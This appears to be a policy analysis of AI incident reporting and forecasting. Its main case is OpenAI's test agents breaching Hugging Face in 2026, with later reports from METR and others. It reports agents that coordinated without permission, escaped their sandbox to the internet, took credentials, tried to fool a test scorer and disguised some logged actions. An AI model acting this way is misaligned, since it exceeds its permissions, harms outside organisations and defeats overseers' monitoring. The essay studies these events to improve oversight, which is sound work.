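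Being able to trace agents would have helped immediately in the Hugging Face case. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to one of OpenAI's own tests. Until then, Hugging Face could not have known whom to ask for an explanation.

The recommendation on near misses is the most contentious, because the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for reporting most of them. The volume of reports is also a problem. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If each attempt counted as a near miss, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read.

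Arnold and Llerena would have developers report the events most likely to change what people believe about the risk. These are events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. Regulators could stop asking about a type of event once they understood it well. This makes sense for forecasting accidents, since the hundredth report of a familiar trick adds little. But regulators would still need counts of familiar events to estimate how often they happen.

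They would also accept slower reports for most incidents, so that engineers could deal with the emergency first. A developer might send a one-line notice immediately and a full account later. Regulators would need the power to demand missing details. In the Hugging Face incident, they might ask how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received, and whether OpenAI had seen warning signs.

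An international incident-reporting pilot, also under discussion in October 2026, would need shared definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition existed in July 2025. Because definitions differ, a database built from official reports would have recorded the Hugging Face breach in Europe but not in California.

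### Proposals for forecasts

None of GovAI's seven recommendations deals with forecasts, but governments could obtain more of them in several ways.

They could also share the estimates they already receive with AI institutes in other countries, which Thurnherr suggests deciding case by case. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with other countries under an agreement that protects it. The AI Office could then tell a British or American institute when each signatory expects to reach the next tier. But every new recipient adds some risk of a leak, and companies may write vaguer estimates if they expect many people to read them. Sharing only the pooled estimates would avoid most of these problems.

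Governments could also require developers to give Belfield's list of details, including expected capability, before training starts. The AI Act already requires part of this. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's test for systemic risk, which depends mainly on training compute. In California, the public report on a new model isn't due until the developer releases the model.

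If the EU notice included each model's expected capability, officials would have a forecast they could check within months. The forecast would be most useful if developers recorded predicted scores on specific tests, as OpenAI did privately for GPT-4. But much of a model's capability now comes from work after the main training run, so developers might have to give wide ranges or update the notice several times.

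A more ambitious idea would make legal duties depend on forecasts. For example, a rule might require stronger security once the forecast chance of a model reaching a dangerous tier within a year exceeds 20%. Defences would then be in place before the model existed, rather than after it had failed a test.

But a company that has to obey the rule shouldn't be the only one making the forecast. If it believes the chance is 25%, it can say 19% and avoid the duty while barely hurting its forecasting score. An average of six developers' forecasts is harder to manipulate, since one company that lowers its forecast by six percentage points moves the average by just one. If all six do it, the average falls by the full six. Forecasts from independent experts, who would not be subject to the duty, would be a useful check.

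The EU Code already contains a trigger of this kind, but without a numerical threshold. If a signatory can reasonably foresee that a currently acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures before going further. The timeline estimates could help enforce this. A company that told the AI Office it had a 60% chance of reaching a dangerous tier within six months could hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. But this also gives companies a reason to estimate later dates.

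## How information travelled after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into the systems of real organisations, often during misconfigured tests. The law left developers much choice about when to disclose these incidents, so the dates show roughly how quickly news of an accident becomes public. The public heard about the Hugging Face breach within five days, but only because the victim announced it. In the other cases with known dates, the news took about three months or longer to come out.

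### Dates and delays

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Those affected knew | Authorities knew | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Of the breach by 13 July, of OpenAI's role on 20 July | By 16 July | Of the breach on 16 July, of OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | 10 September | – |
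| Anthropic's incidents | From April | About three months after an April event | – | – | 30 July |
| Meta's incident | – | – | – | – | 5 August |
| Google's incident | May | – | – | – | September |

A dash means the date is unclear. The table has no column for rivals because there is no public evidence that any developer privately warned another.

Hugging Face noticed the breach within two days of its start. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible nine days after the breach began, and told the public a day later. Detailed reports followed 46 days after the breach began.

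The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. Google confirmed its May event 93 to 152 days after it occurred, depending on the exact dates. Anthropic made its disclosure 91 to 120 days after its earliest event. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations.

A developer can take a long time to report an incident without having hidden it. Anthropic overlooked its April event for about three months, so most of the delay passed before the company knew it had anything to report. It isn't clear how much of Google's delay came before Google found out about its incident, because the date it found out isn't clear.

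### How OpenAI learned of its own breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model had powered the attack. It had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The public still didn't know who the attacker was.

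OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as an ordinary customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity by OpenAI's agents inside the company's own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own inquiry, so a single exchange was enough to connect the two investigations.

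OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the breach "a significant security incident". A week later the company added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It was still notifying the owners of services its agents had used, so some of those affected may have learned they were involved well after Hugging Face did.

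Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were already demanding more information. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. By 29 July, Hugging Face, the victim, had published its own technical report, about four weeks before OpenAI's detailed account came out. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

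### Warnings that stalled inside OpenAI

The information had first failed to travel within OpenAI itself. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article of August notes that the behaviour behind the breach emerged more than two months beforehand. The technical report by OpenAI gives the dates:

| Date | What happened | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | About 46 |
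| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to a hacking test and its improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | 6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs | 4 |

The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security flaw and fixed that flaw. A day after the tests resumed, the agents found a new way to exchange messages and another route to the internet. OpenAI now accepts that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

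OpenAI was much quicker to warn its software supplier. It told JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, about the flaw on 6 July, one day after discovering the compromise. It had no equally clear routine for reporting agents that cooperate without permission, and its staff would have had trouble saying who outside the company needed to know.

It has since tightened its internal rules. Staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The new protocol also covers who decides when to notify affected parties, but sets no comparable deadline for telling them.

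### What METR's investigation added

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days three researchers spent at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

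The investigation also changed the likely explanation for the break-in. In July OpenAI had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had found a way to work out the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the program would check how they had obtained them.

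This matters for preventing a repeat because hiding the answers better would help against agents trying to steal them, but would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, agreed that most of the agents already had the right answer, yet called looking up solutions online a primary driver.

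The two reports also seem to disagree on whether agents falsified their records. METR estimated that about 7% of the records it reviewed contained actions disguised as other actions, all on a small scale. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. They may be describing different records. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't address the difference.

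### What METR could not see

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover the behaviour in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's response. METR therefore couldn't check when OpenAI first knew of the problem. The dates of the early warnings come from OpenAI alone, though the company had little reason to invent warnings it had failed to act on.

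METR also didn't assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. Other developers would need to know both to estimate the chance of something similar happening to them.

OpenAI gave METR a lot of access, within limits. It first provided about 285 agent records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300 records. They substantially expanded and revised their report because of the extra records. They still had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

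Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. METR says these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges considering whether a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

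A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The complaint is fair about the scope, because OpenAI helped decide that nobody would examine its own response. But no law required OpenAI to let investigators in, and without METR the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of the motive.

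### One contractor, several developers

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was involved in both Meta's incident and Google's. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear from that description whose models were involved, or whether these were the incidents that Meta and Google confirmed or additional ones. The public record doesn't establish whether Irregular had any role in Anthropic's incidents or the Medicare incident.

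A contractor that works for several developers can spread both mistakes and corrections among them. If Irregular used a similar faulty setup for two clients, fixing it after the first incident could have prevented the second, though it isn't clear whether the two tests shared a fault or which incident happened first. Contractors that work for rivals normally have to keep each client's problems confidential, but they could still tell other clients to check a particular setting without saying why.

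There is no public record of Irregular passing on such a warning either. OpenAI's report describes contacts with JFrog, Hugging Face and other affected companies, but no private warning to rival developers. A warning could have gone through the Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't publish what its members exchange, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that there was no warning.

An early warning could have helped. If Google had noticed its event in May and told the others, Anthropic would have had a reason to search its records about two months before it found its own event. By late May, at least three developers had evidence of agents going somewhere they shouldn't have. Any that noticed may have taken it for an isolated oddity, and Anthropic hadn't yet found its event.

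OpenAI's public disclosure may have served as a warning to other developers. Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI's first statement, and Meta followed six days later. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission led the other two companies to check their records, or made it easier for them to speak. The timing could also be a coincidence, since all three companies had been testing increasingly capable agents.

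### Had anyone seen it coming?

People in the field had expected something like the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", but it assumed that a deliberate attacker was behind the agents. The agents actually came from a developer's own safety test, which is a different risk and calls for different precautions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR said that Anthropic, too, had reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat. These reports described past events, but readers could have used them to predict similar incidents.

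OpenAI published a post about safety and alignment in models that work on tasks for a long time in the week of 21 July, after the breach had ended, so it doesn't count as a forecast of the breach. OpenAI also cited the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long and complex cyber operations. That finding was evidence of what the models could do if told to attack, but much weaker evidence of whether they would attack a stranger unprompted.

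OpenAI could have made a better forecast from its own records. The test's creators estimate that around 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found afterwards that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. Someone who had looked at that trend in June and knew how many tasks were impossible could have predicted trouble.

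Nobody seems to have connected the available information. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on the coding assistants its staff used, which suggests it expected less danger from research tests. Anthropic's February risk report rated the chance of a catastrophe, so a breach that injured nobody does not show whether that rating was right. No developer is known to have published beforehand a probability that its agents would break into another organisation.

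The breach prompted OpenAI to make two predictions, neither with a date or a probability. In August it said that many outside models "will soon reach comparable capabilities" and that companies should treat attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat.

### Reasons for the delays

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases, the two where the delay can be measured, most of it came from failing to detect the incident. Stricter reporting deadlines would have saved little time in either case. OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

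The need to investigate is a good reason for much of the 36-day wait between OpenAI's first statement and its full report. The incident was huge, and the company's first account of the agents' motive was at best incomplete. Dubach defends dated corrections of this kind because they preserve a record of what a company knew at each stage. But the need to investigate is a weaker excuse for the delay in disclosing facts that OpenAI already had. In May, a team had seen agents exchanging messages, but the company did not publicly mention a message board until 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference.

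Security can justify withholding technical details until a supplier has fixed a flaw, but it's a poor reason to conceal that an incident happened. OpenAI announced the breach while JFrog was still working on repairs, and left out the details that would have helped an attacker.

OpenAI also hired outside lawyers, along with the security company CrowdStrike and other experts to assist them. Companies often arrange investigations this way to keep the findings confidential if someone sues. This could delay publication or limit what is published, but there's no direct evidence that it did so here.

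The effect of reputation is the hardest to measure, because a company worried about its image can give any of the other reasons instead. OpenAI spoke publicly one day after it linked the incident to Hugging Face. By then the victim had gone public and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so silence would have been risky. A company whose victim knows nothing is under much less pressure to disclose. The longer delays in the other cases would fit this explanation, but too many dates are missing to test it.

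### Incidents that can't be timed

The table can include only incidents that have become public, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all incidents become public after 20 days and the other half after 200. Someone who checks 100 days after the incidents will see only the first half and calculate an average delay of 20 days, when the true average is 110. By early October 2026, nobody could have observed a delay of more than about four months for an event in June.

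The missing cases probably also differ in kind from the known ones. A victim may never notice an intrusion that breaks nothing, and a developer that doesn't search its old test records won't find one there. None of the recent incidents came to light through mandatory reporting. GovAI observes that the public learned of them through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves.

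Even the Hugging Face breach could have stayed unsolved. The agents had lost their access by 13 July, and OpenAI linked them to the breach a week later only because they had gone on to attack OpenAI's own network and set off an alarm.
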